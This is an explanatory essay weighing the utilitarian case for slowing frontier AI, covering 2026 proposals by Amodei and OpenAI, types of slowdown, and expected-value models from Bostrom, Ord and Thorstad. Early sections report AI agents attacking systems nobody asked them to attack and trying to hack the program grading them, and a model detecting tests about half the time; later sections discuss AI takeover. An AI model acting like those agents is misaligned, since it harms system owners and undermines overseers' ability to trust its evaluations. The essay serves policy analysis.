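# Would slowing frontier AI do more good than harm? The utilitarian case, the cost of coordination and the objections

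## What a slowdown is and how a utilitarian would judge it

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. A slowdown is a deliberate cut in the pace at which frontier AI improves. It is coordinated when several developers or states undertake it by agreement or under common rules. People have publicly discussed the idea since at least 2023. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies took up the idea, saying that safety work could no longer keep pace with their products.

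Utilitarianism is the moral theory that ranks choices by the total welfare they produce. To judge a slowdown, a utilitarian weighs the disaster that extra time may avert against the later arrival of cures and wealth, and the difficulty of getting rivals to keep to the same pace.

### The proposals of 2026

Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), he argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can catch up. He had thought little of the idea in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world and it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Two things changed his mind. First, AI systems had begun to help build their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he believed this had made progress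 drastically faster since about the summer. Second, it came to light in July that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

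Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check whether it trains and safeguards its models as it claims. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee in a similar way. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way. Third, the United States and other democracies would seek terms with authoritarian governments, to the extent that compliance can be verified. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and on its own. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Amodei did not want the plan to let China overtake the United States, and that he paired it with limits on chip exports and better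 protection against model theft. He wanted training to continue, but he hoped for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, which developers could spend on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend.

The phrase was already in use. Employees of AI companies had published an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, and Amodei's essay links to it.

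His main rivals agreed with him, at least in public. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Sam Altman of OpenAI accepted the need to pace frontier development and the use of outside evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" and repeated an earlier suggestion that competitors review one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the essay to his own plan for an industry standards body, which would test frontier models and could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe. But it is easy to agree in public. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* says the 1975 Asilomar conference helped keep new DNA technologies from advancing faster than scientists' understanding of their risks, but adds that commercial rivals rarely show such restraint.

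President Donald Trump rejected the idea within two days. He told journalists that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He also said the only guardrail the country needed was a smart president (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). Garekar, in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), attributes the refusal to Trump's view of AI as a contest with China that light regulation helps America win. Some of his allies also thought the executives' worries were overblown or self-serving.

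On 30 November Amodei published a sequel sketching a federal law, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes its five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it. Evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies would have to wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and they would have to meet set safety thresholds before going further. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which could lengthen over time. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude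 update* (2026) reports that Amodei would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January.

Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published a different scheme the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety techniques and people's own capabilities improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the main difference between the schemes is that decisions would be made by agreement among laboratories in OpenAI's and by law in Amodei's. OpenAI did not say who would check that laboratories kept to their limits, or what would happen to one that didn't.

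Other critics thought all of this was too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI outright. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's plan would keep progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI liked much of the essay but doubted Anthropic. He pointed out that the one federal bill its lobbyists had promoted would have overridden some state laws on AI and narrowed the government's power to block dangerous models. But Amodei writes that federal law should set a minimum standard and that states should be free to go further in most areas. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

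As of early December, none of these schemes was American law, but the White House had a voluntary accord with six technology companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These milestones concern monitoring and do not limit how fast the companies develop AI. The politics may shift, since Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*.

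### Slower, paused, halted on a condition, or banned

People who argue about "slowing AI" often have different measures in mind. The mildest would let frontier AI keep improving, but more slowly. Rodriguez (2026), in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes one way to do this, in which governments cap the computing power a company may use to train a single model and gradually raise the cap. But engineers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power, which weakens the cap. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, reportedly needed only a fraction of the usual amount for a model that rivalled the best American ones in early 2025.

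Amodei's waiting period instead lasts a fixed number of days, and it may gain less time than it seems to. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in a model of how AI speeds up AI research, built by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers in the model keep working with the best system already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. These figures come from a single forecasting model, and a different account of how AI research works could give others. Still, four months is much less than the "extra year or two" in Amodei's first essay.

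A pause stops progress for a time. The Sanders–Casar bill would impose one by suspending advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Companies have also paused on their own, as OpenAI did for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten its security.

A conditional halt has no fixed length. Developers continue as they like until a model shows some dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks, and then they must stop making it more powerful until they can prove that they control it. OpenAI's thresholds and the last of Amodei's five elements are examples. Rodriguez likes that the delay lasts exactly as long as the problem does, but she worries about the proof. Testers found that OpenAI's Astra model could detect about half the time that it was being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour outside it. The halt may also come late,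 since the dangerous model already exists by then and somebody could steal it. The threshold is also hard to define. OpenAI wants to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text, but its chief scientist has conceded that the figure is difficult to compare between laboratories.

A permanent ban prohibits some kinds of AI with no end date. The Sanders–Casar bill would impose one on AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities. The bill also includes a pause, which would end once the rules existed.

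Existing products would survive nearly every kind of slowdown. Rodriguez points out that even in the strictest short-term case, where every company stopped building more powerful systems tomorrow, people could use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini exactly as they do today, and businesses and researchers could keep finding new uses for them. Under a slower pace, users would also get better versions, but later. Under a conditional halt, products already on sale would stay available, and the model that triggered the halt would have to wait. Only under a permanent ban would their survival depend on how the law was drafted. Today's products would remain if they fell below the legal line, but Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI is overtaking people "in domain after domain", and the law would have to specify how many domains an AI must overtake people in before it is banned.

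These measures are easier to compare as lengths of delay. A two-year slowdown means that advanced AI arrives two years later than it otherwise would have. Stopping completely for two years would cause that delay, and so would progressing at half speed for four.

### What a utilitarian adds up

Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill gave utilitarianism its classical form in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Its basic quantity is welfare, or how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Utilitarians disagree about what makes a life go well. Some say it is pleasure and freedom from suffering, some say it is the satisfaction of desires, and others say it is a list of goods such as health, knowledge and friendship. The disagreement matters less here because disease, poverty and early death are bad on all of these accounts.

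Utilitarians are impartial, meaning they count everyone's welfare equally, so to them an American lead over China has no value in itself. It matters only if the world's people, Chinese citizens included, would fare better under an American lead than under a Chinese one.

A utilitarian then adds the gains and losses to different people into one sum, a step called aggregation, and chooses the option with the highest total. A very large number of modest gains can therefore outweigh a grave loss to a few people, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

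Nobody knows what a slowdown would lead to, so a utilitarian would judge it by its expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose one health programme is certain to save 100 lives, while another has a one in ten chance of saving 2,000 and otherwise saves nobody. The expected numbers are 100 and 200, so the utilitarian chooses the second, even though it will probably save nobody. A slowdown is somewhat similar, because if AI would have turned out well anyway, the delay prevents no disaster and only postpones the benefits.

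### Where utilitarians part ways

Two people can accept all of that and still disagree about slowing AI, mainly because they count different people. The total view counts the welfare of everyone who will ever live, including people whose existence depends on what we choose now. Human extinction would then prevent all the welfare of future generations, so even a small cut in its probability can do a great deal of good. A person-affecting view counts only effects on particular people, which in this debate usually means those now alive. Extinction is still terrible on that view, but the loss is limited to the remaining years of some eight billion people, many of whom will die of old age or illness if a cure comes two years late. Amodei writes in his first essay that his father died of a disease for which a cure came only a few years later.

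Another disagreement is over whether welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. Economists value a future dollar below a present one partly because people will probably be richer later and will miss a dollar less, and few utilitarians object to that. Discounting welfare itself is more controversial. At 1% a year, a given amount of welfare shrinks to about 37% of its value after a century and to roughly one twenty-thousandth after a millennium, so even a low rate removes most of the distant future's value from the total. Many utilitarians reject such a rate because a toothache in 2126 will hurt as much as one today. They do allow a discount for the chance that nobody will be alive then.

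Prioritarianism holds that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Strictly speaking, it is a close relative of utilitarianism rather than a version of it. A simple model adds up the square roots of people's welfare levels instead of the levels themselves. Raising someone from 1 to 4 then counts for as much as raising someone else from 81 to 100, although the second gain is more than six times the size. This weighting could change a verdict on AI in either direction. Today's sick and poor have much to gain from fast progress, which makes delay look worse. If future people will be very well off, their welfare carries less weight per head, and a catastrophe would destroy somewhat less of what counts.

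### One inequality for the whole dispute

In what follows, a catastrophe is human extinction caused by AI, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Amodei's botnet would be a disaster on the scale of a bad recession and would not qualify. With that definition, a slowdown is worth it for a utilitarian if

**s × Δ × V > D + C + (1 − s) × H**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | the chance that coordination holds |
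| Δ | the fall in the chance of catastrophe if it does hold |
| V | the value at stake: what the world loses in a catastrophe |
| D | the cost of delay: welfare lost because the benefits of advanced AI arrive later, less any smaller harms that the delay prevents |
| C | the direct cost of reaching, verifying and enforcing the slowdown |
| H | the extra harm if coordination fails |

The last three need the same unit of welfare as V, while s and Δ are probabilities.

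The formula comes from comparing the expected value of the future with and without a slowdown. Suppose the chance of catastrophe without a slowdown is p, and the world after a catastrophe has a value of zero. Without a slowdown, the future is worth (1 − p) × V. With one, the future is worth (1 − p + Δ) × V if coordination holds, which has probability s, and (1 − p) × V − H if it fails, which has probability 1 − s. The costs of the slowdown, D and C, are subtracted whether or not coordination holds. The expected value with a slowdown minus the expected value without one is therefore s × Δ × V − (1 − s) × H − D − C, which must be positive for the slowdown to do more good than harm.

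The original level of risk, p, no longer appears, except that D depends on it slightly, since nobody loses by waiting for benefits that a catastrophe would have destroyed anyway. Someone who puts the risk at 90% and thinks no amount of time would lower it has no reason here to slow down, whereas someone who puts it at 2% and thinks two years would halve it may have a good one. Amodei makes a related point in his second essay when he rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of dice with fixed odds. In these terms, he is saying that people's actions can change p.

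The size of H depends on how a slowdown fails. It might only waste some effort, or it might leave careful developers behind while reckless ones press on, raising the chance of catastrophe by δ. In the second case H includes δ × V, so the value at stake appears on both sides. Even if delay and coordination cost nothing, the slowdown would then pass only if s × Δ were larger than (1 − s) × δ. An enormous V is therefore not enough to justify a slowdown, however many future generations it includes. The formula also slightly understates the case for a slowdown, because it subtracts the full cost of delay even when coordination collapses after a few weeks.

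Much of the 2026 debate is implicitly about these terms. In his second essay, Amodei gives three reasons against a pause. His fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first concerns H, and the benefits that people would have to wait for are D. His belief that companies can build AI safely without stopping implies that a complete stop would add little to Δ. The blogger thezvi wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it, which is the case where s equals 1. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project raise a different concern about H. Common Dreams reports their fear that case-by-case regulation would let companies continue dangerously with official approval.

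The two sides balance when Δ equals the break-even risk reduction, (D + C + (1 − s) × H) ÷ (s × V). A slowdown does more good than harm if its Δ is above this value.

In the test case used here to compare verdicts, the leading developers and states agree on a two-year slowdown that, if it holds, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 15%. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a forecast; some informed people would put both percentages far higher and others far lower. Two years is the upper end of what Amodei hoped for, and almost six times the delay that Gould and Bostock derive from a 60-day wait. Δ is 0.05, or five percentage points. Out of a hundred such worlds in which the agreement held, eighty would have avoided catastrophe without the slowdown and fifteen would suffer it anyway. The slowdown would save the other five, and people in all hundred would have waited two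 years.

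## The case for slowing when future generations count

On the total view, whether a slowdown is worthwhile depends on how many future lives are at stake. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could hold 10²³ people at a time. This assumes that it contains about ten trillion stars and that an advanced civilisation could support ten billion people around an average star. Bostrom considered the figure cautious because it also assumes that everyone has a biological body. If computers can run conscious minds, he estimated that the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ lives per century.

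These numbers seem to be an argument for speed. Even on the cautious figure, each second of delay in settling the supercluster means losing more than ten trillion potential lives, so hardly any charity could do as much good as someone who brought the date forward by a second. The waste in Bostrom's title is this loss from delay, but later writers often use the phrase for what humanity would lose by never expanding at all, according to a wiki entry also called *Astronomical waste*.

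Bostrom nevertheless concluded that utilitarians should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas human decisions might delay expansion into space by years or decades. Suppose the settled future would last one billion years, each about as good as the next. A one-year delay then loses a billionth of the total value. Cutting the risk of losing everything by one percentage point saves a hundredth, or ten million times as much. Since galaxies last longer than one billion years, Bostrom could say that cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

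Population size cancels out of this comparison. If each star supported ten people instead of ten billion, the loss from delay and the loss from extinction would shrink by the same factor, so the exchange rate between them would not change. That rate depends on how long the future lasts compared with the delay. The argument also depends on counting people who do not exist yet. Bostrom wrote that a utilitarian who cares only about existing people would have to balance the risk of catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age first.

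### Arriving later and ending up somewhere worse

The philosopher Toby Ord has worked out a more general version of the comparison. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws the future as a curve, with time along the bottom and the value humanity achieves per year as the height. The area under the curve is the total value of the future, V. It equals the average height, v̄, multiplied by the duration, τ. Ord then asks how much area different changes would add:

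| Change | What happens to the curve | Value added |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Everything happens earlier by a time t | (final height − present height) × t |
| Speed-up | Progress runs faster for good, by a factor g | (final height − v̄) × (1 − 1/g) × τ |
| Gain | Every year improves by a fixed amount a | a × τ |
| Enhancement | Every year improves by a factor g | (g − 1) × v̄ × τ |
| Lower near-term risk | The chance of surviving rises by a factor g | (g − 1) × v̄ × τ |

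The first two formulas assume that humanity's end has a fixed date, set by something like the death of the sun.

A delay is the reverse of an advancement. If the end date is fixed, a two-year delay means humanity spends two more years at today's level and two fewer at the final level. The loss is the same whether the future lasts a thousand years or a billion, because the duration τ does not appear in the formula. The value of lowering risk, however, grows with τ. Ord finds that for a species that lasts a million years, bringing progress forward by a year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival, and he thinks the latter is much easier to achieve.

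The end date may not be fixed, though. If some later invention would destroy humanity soon after its discovery, a delay would postpone the end too. Humanity would then keep all of the later part of the curve and gain two extra years at today's level. Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that this uncertainty undermines the general case for faster progress. He recommends finding out how progress and extinction are connected, or else working on "where we are going, rather than just how soon we get there".

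Ord's distinction also separates a slowdown, which moves the curve to the right, from a permanent ban on advanced AI, which might lower the curve permanently. Even if a ban removed all of the test case's 20% risk, it would be worth having only if the future without advanced AI were at least 80% as good as the future with it. The length of the future can't settle whether it would be, because a longer future increases the value of both.

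### The test case on the total view

At Bostrom's exchange rate, a two-year delay does more good than harm if it reduces risk by more than about 0.0000002 percentage points. In the test case, the delay reduces risk by five percentage points, which is 25 million times as much. If the future population is 10²³ people at any one time and each lives a century, the delay means about 2 × 10²¹ fewer lives. If that future lasts a billion years, the five-point reduction in risk saves about 5 × 10²⁸ lives in expectation.

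The conclusion holds even without space settlement. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts a million years, roughly the typical lifespan of a species, the break-even reduction rises to about 0.0002 points. The reduction in the test case is still 25,000 times that.

A two-year delay does more harm than good only if two years make up a sizeable share of the future. If coordination holds, the delay raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80% to 85%. To cancel that gain, it would have to destroy about 6% of the future's value, or about 3% for each year of delay, since 94% of 85 is roughly 80. If every year after the arrival of advanced AI were equally good, the delay would destroy that much only if the future lasted 34 years or less.

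A few assumptions could produce such a loss. One is discounting welfare at more than 3% a year, though the 1% rate that removes most of the distant future's value would not be enough. Another is that the value humanity achieves rises by more than 3% a year until a fixed end date, in which case a two-year delay would reduce all later value by more than 6%. Ord doubts that value can grow exponentially for so long, and his doubt is reasonable, because 3% growth for 10,000 years would multiply it by more than 10¹²⁰. He suggests that physical limits might instead allow value to grow with the cube of time, as a civilisation spreads out in all directions. A delay would then lose about four times the share of value that it loses when every year is equal, which is still negligible over a million years.

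So far this assumes that the slowdown holds. A large margin does not help if a failed attempt raises the risk of catastrophe. If failure added one percentage point to that risk, for example, the agreement would need better than a one-in-six chance of holding. If failure added nothing, a margin of 25 million would seem to make even a very small chance of success enough, though many philosophers distrust reasoning in which tiny probabilities of vast gains decide everything.

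### If AI successors have good lives

An asteroid that killed everyone would probably leave no civilisation behind, but an AI takeover might leave one run by AIs, which could go on to settle the galaxy. If those AIs were conscious and lived well, their welfare would count for utilitarians, who have traditionally cared about whether a being can suffer or flourish and not about its species. Some critics therefore argue that the usual case for delay depends on an unstated preference for the human species and so isn't really utilitarian. They compare a takeover with the way each generation dies and leaves the world to the next. They agree that killing everyone now alive would be terrible, but don't accept that a takeover would destroy the value of the whole future.

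In his 2003 argument, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Human extinction need not meet that definition if a flourishing civilisation of AIs that originated on Earth survived. His exchange rate therefore applies to the loss of a valuable future, and applying it to human extinction by AI requires a further argument that extinction would cause that loss.

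If a is the value of an AI-run future as a fraction of the value of a human-run one, the slowdown's benefit in the test case is 0.05 × (1 − a) × V instead of 0.05 × V. If AI successors would do half as well as humanity, the benefit halves, and the slowdown still passes by a factor of more than 12 million at Bostrom's rate. If their future would be just as good, the benefit to future generations disappears and only the interests of people now alive remain. If it would be better, the slowdown does harm on the total view even if nothing is lost by waiting.

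Nobody knows a, so an expected-value calculation uses its average. If AIs have an even chance of being unconscious and would otherwise do as well as people, that average is one half. If AIs might instead suffer on a vast scale, the average could be negative, and preventing a takeover would be worth more than Bostrom's argument implies. The critics answer that people who know almost nothing about AI civilisations have no more reason to expect them to be worse than to expect them to be better.

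There are some reasons to expect a future run by AIs after a takeover to be worse than one run by people. Those AIs would have killed or permanently disempowered eight billion people, which suggests that they gave little weight to the welfare of others. People usually want good lives for themselves and their children, whereas an AI could pursue a goal that has nothing to do with anyone's welfare. A human-run future could also contain a great many happy AIs. If people stayed in control, they could find out which machines are conscious before deciding what to build, and a takeover would remove that choice.

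But developers train AIs on human writing, so the AIs may share more human values than a randomly chosen mind would. People have also treated other sentient beings badly when it was profitable, as in factory farming, and might do the same to conscious machines. It seems reasonable to put the average of a below one, but that judgement rests on speculation about AI motives and consciousness. Under the total view, this objection can reverse the verdict, and assuming a longer future doesn't answer it.

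### If the other dangers never go away

Bostrom's calculation assumes that if humanity survives its present dangers, it has a good chance of lasting for a very long time. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that people who think humanity faces high risk should place less value on reducing it. A simple model shows how this can be true. Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. It can then expect to complete (1 − r) ÷ r centuries, which is 99 if the risk is 1% per century and four if it is 20%.

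Stranger still, the model implies that removing all of this century's risk, while leaving later centuries as dangerous as before, is worth exactly one century of life, whether the risk was 1% or 50%. A higher risk means there is more to prevent now, but it also shortens the future of the people saved, and the two effects cancel.

Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) cites an estimate from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that existential risk this century is nearly one in five. If risks other than AI stayed at 20% per century forever, humanity would last about another 450 years on average. That assumption is probably generous to Thorstad, since AI accounts for part of such estimates. In the test case, it would raise the break-even risk reduction from Bostrom's 0.0000002 percentage points to about 0.36 percentage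 points.

This is an increase of almost two million times, so a slowdown that cut risk by a tenth of a percentage point would now do more harm than good. The test case would still do more good than harm, because its five-point cut is about 14 times the new threshold. But it would need at least a 7% chance of holding, even if a failed attempt did no damage. For the test case to do more harm than good even if it were certain to hold, the other risks would have to reach about 3% a year, or a 95% chance of extinction per century. Thorstad does not conclude that people can ignore such threats.

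*High risk, low reward* argues that the best way to restore most of the astronomical value is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that today's dangers are temporary and that humanity will soon be much safer. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis has little support. Advanced AI that pursues the right aims might make it true by preventing wars and pandemics or protecting people against other AIs. Anyone who expects this should place a high value on the future after a successful transition, but they also have a reason to want the transition sooner.

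### If waiting is dangerous too

People who wait for safer AI remain exposed to nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers that an aligned AI might have prevented. A simple model can weigh these dangers against the risk from AI itself. Suppose that AI built today would cause a catastrophe with probability q, and that safety research lowers q by about 10% a year. Suppose also that the other dangers threaten extinction at a constant yearly rate until an aligned AI removes them. If only humanity's long-term survival matters, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as research raises the chance of survival by a larger proportion than the other dangers lower it. This means that 0.1 × q ÷ (1 − q) must be larger than the yearly rate of the other dangers.

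| Other dangers, per year | AI risk at which waiting stops paying | Best wait if AI risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 30 years |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 14 years |
| 1% | 9.1% | 8 years |
| 2.5% | 20% | None |

In this model, a two-year delay would be too short unless the other dangers exceeded about 2% a year. The model also shows why a government might deploy AI sooner than a utilitarian would like. A state that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would accept a 9% risk from AI, although humanity as a whole might do better to wait until the risk had fallen to 1%. Publishing a new safety technique could increase the total danger if it made AI safe enough for that state to deploy but still too risky for humanity as a whole.

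McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, tried to estimate how much existential risk a delay in building superintelligent AI would remove and how much it would add. He guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. Waiting also exposes humanity to other dangers, including nuclear war, climate change and asteroids. Using estimates from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, he put their total risk at 0.003% a year, about 300 times less than the yearly gain from research. If these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait for centuries.

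Dangerous new technologies are a more serious problem for delay. Using figures from the same book, McAleese calculated that engineered pandemics and other future technologies carried a risk of about 8% this century, close to the 10% for AI. If aligned AI came first, it could help people get through the arrival of these technologies safely. But rushing AI leaves less time to make it safe, so McAleese preferred to slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones.

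Spread evenly over the century, an 8% risk comes to less than 0.2 percentage points in two years. These figures are all rough guesses, but the test case would fail only if the other dangers reached about 6% over the two years, more than 30 times as much. The risk may not arrive evenly, since one breakthrough in biology could concentrate much of it in a short period. But AI itself may help people make biological weapons, in which case slowing frontier AI would delay some of that danger too.

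*Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), is less favourable to delay. In its basic model, the risk in any period depends on the level of technology, so faster progress takes humanity through each dangerous level more quickly. If risk eventually falls towards zero, speed improves the odds of survival, and if it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping is the worst choice because humanity would then face the same yearly risk forever. A richer society will also pay more for safety, which is another reason to speed up progress.

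Their result applies when every relevant technology and safeguard speeds up together, but a slowdown of frontier AI is meant to hold back one technology while safety research continues. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which this difference decides whether humanity survives. In it, safeguards improve only with time, and the danger at any moment is proportional to the level of technology divided by the square of the time elapsed. If technology grows more slowly than in proportion to time, the total risk stays finite and humanity may survive indefinitely. If it grows faster than that, catastrophe is eventually certain.

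They also separate the risk of living with a technology from the risk of introducing it. If introducing each new technology is like pulling the trigger once in Russian roulette, doing it sooner or later doesn't change the danger. A two-year delay helps only if people use the time to reduce the risk, as the test case assumes they do. If safety research can make progress only by studying more capable models, a slowdown would hold back that research too, and the five-point fall in risk could shrink to almost nothing.

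## The case for little or no delay when only people now alive count

All the arguments in the last section include the interests of people who do not exist yet. On a person-affecting view, delay is harder to justify, because it could deprive some people now alive of centuries of life. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) uses a series of models to weigh that loss against the risk of catastrophe. In many of them, people alive today do best if superintelligence arrives soon, even if there is a considerable risk that it kills everyone.

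Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and those chances add up. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds it brings many more years in better health. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and a superintelligence with the right aims might be able to prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom therefore rejects the common comparison of AI development with Russian roulette, because a person can stay safe by refusing to play roulette, but people will still die if they refuse superintelligence. The heart patient comparison can also support a slowdown, since a patient may do well to postpone the operation if a better surgeon will be available next year.

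### Launching now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never do. If they never do, they live another 40 years on average, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If they launch it and survive, rejuvenation medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, so they live another 1,400 years on average.

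Suppose the launch kills everyone with probability x. The average person can then expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years of life, which is more than the 40 expected without the launch as long as x is below 97%. This threshold depends heavily on what AI can do for medicine. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, x would have to be below 33%.

The 97% figure comes from comparing a launch with never having superintelligence at all, so it bears on a permanent ban but is little help in judging a delay. A patient might accept a 97% risk from an operation that will never get safer, but still refuse to have it this year if waiting could reduce the risk. The model is still a strong argument against a ban. At the test case's 20% risk, launching gives people now alive 1,120 expected years, or 28 times what they would get under a ban.

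The 97% figure also depends on averaging. At that level of risk, everyone would probably die on launch day, but a 3% chance of a very long life is enough to offset this in the average. When readers objected, Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" on this basis would be highly misleading.

Finally, x is the chance that everyone dies. If a misaligned AI might spare some people, x is lower than the chance of misalignment. Bostrom concludes that the tolerable chance of misaligned AI could then be higher still, perhaps even 100%. But he counts a failed launch as zero further years of life, never as something worse than death. Several readers pointed out that an AI, or the people who control it, could also keep others alive in misery, and any real chance of that would lower the threshold.

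### How long to wait

In the more useful model, people choose when to launch superintelligence. While they wait, safety research makes it less dangerous, but some of them die.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| t | years until the launch | to be chosen |
| m₀ | yearly death rate before the launch | 1/40, or 2.5% |
| m₁ | yearly death rate after a successful launch | 1/1,400, or 0.07% |
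| p₀ | chance that a launch today would kill everyone | varies |
| r | rate at which research lowers that chance | 0.105 if it falls by 10% a year |

A person's expected remaining years are then

**E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁**

The first part is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow success. The r in the formula is a continuous rate, so for a risk that falls by a fraction g each year, r equals −ln(1 − g), and 10% a year becomes 0.105.

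Setting the slope of E(t) to zero gives the best date:

**t\* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]**

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best launch date is today. Equivalently, the best policy is to wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r), and then launch. Above that level, another month of research saves more expected years of life than are lost to that month's deaths. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the level is 18.6%. A risk that starts at 20% falls to that level in about eight months, and one that starts at 50% takes a little over nine years. If the risk starts at 15%, it is already below the level, so it is best to launch immediately.

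The same formula gives these delays for other rates of progress:

| Risk today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if research is very fast and hardly worthwhile if it is very slow, so the longest delays come from a high starting risk combined with moderate progress. Even these delays last years or a decade or two, whereas the total view could justify waiting for millions of years. A long wait also doesn't guarantee a safe launch. In the bottom left case, people wait 14 years and then launch at a risk of 69%.

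This trade-off is like the one between AI and nuclear war in the last section, with ordinary death added to the dangers of waiting. Ordinary death is far more frequent than extinction, so people who care only about their own survival should stop waiting sooner. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, already drew that conclusion and found it worrying.

### The test case

If people launch now at a risk of 20%, they can expect 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 more years each. If they wait two years, about 4.9% of them die in the meantime, and the rest face a risk of 15%. Their expected years after launch are then 0.951 × 0.85 × 1,400, or 1,132. Adding the roughly two years they live while waiting gives 1,134. The slowdown does more good than harm, but the gain is only 14 years each, just over 1%.

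Each person would lose 53 expected years from a two-year wait with no improvement in safety, and the safer launch gives back 67, which leaves that small gain. To break even, the wait must reduce the risk by about four percentage points. On the total view the threshold was 0.0000002 points, so leaving out future generations raises it by a factor of about 20 million.

Changing the length of the delay would not help much. The risk in the test case falls by 13.4% a year, and if it kept falling at that rate, the best delay would be 2.3 years rather than two. Coordination matters much more. If the two years pass regardless but the risk falls only when the agreement holds, the agreement needs a 79% chance of holding for the delay to do more good than harm. Even a delay that removed all of the 20% risk would justify waiting at most nine years.

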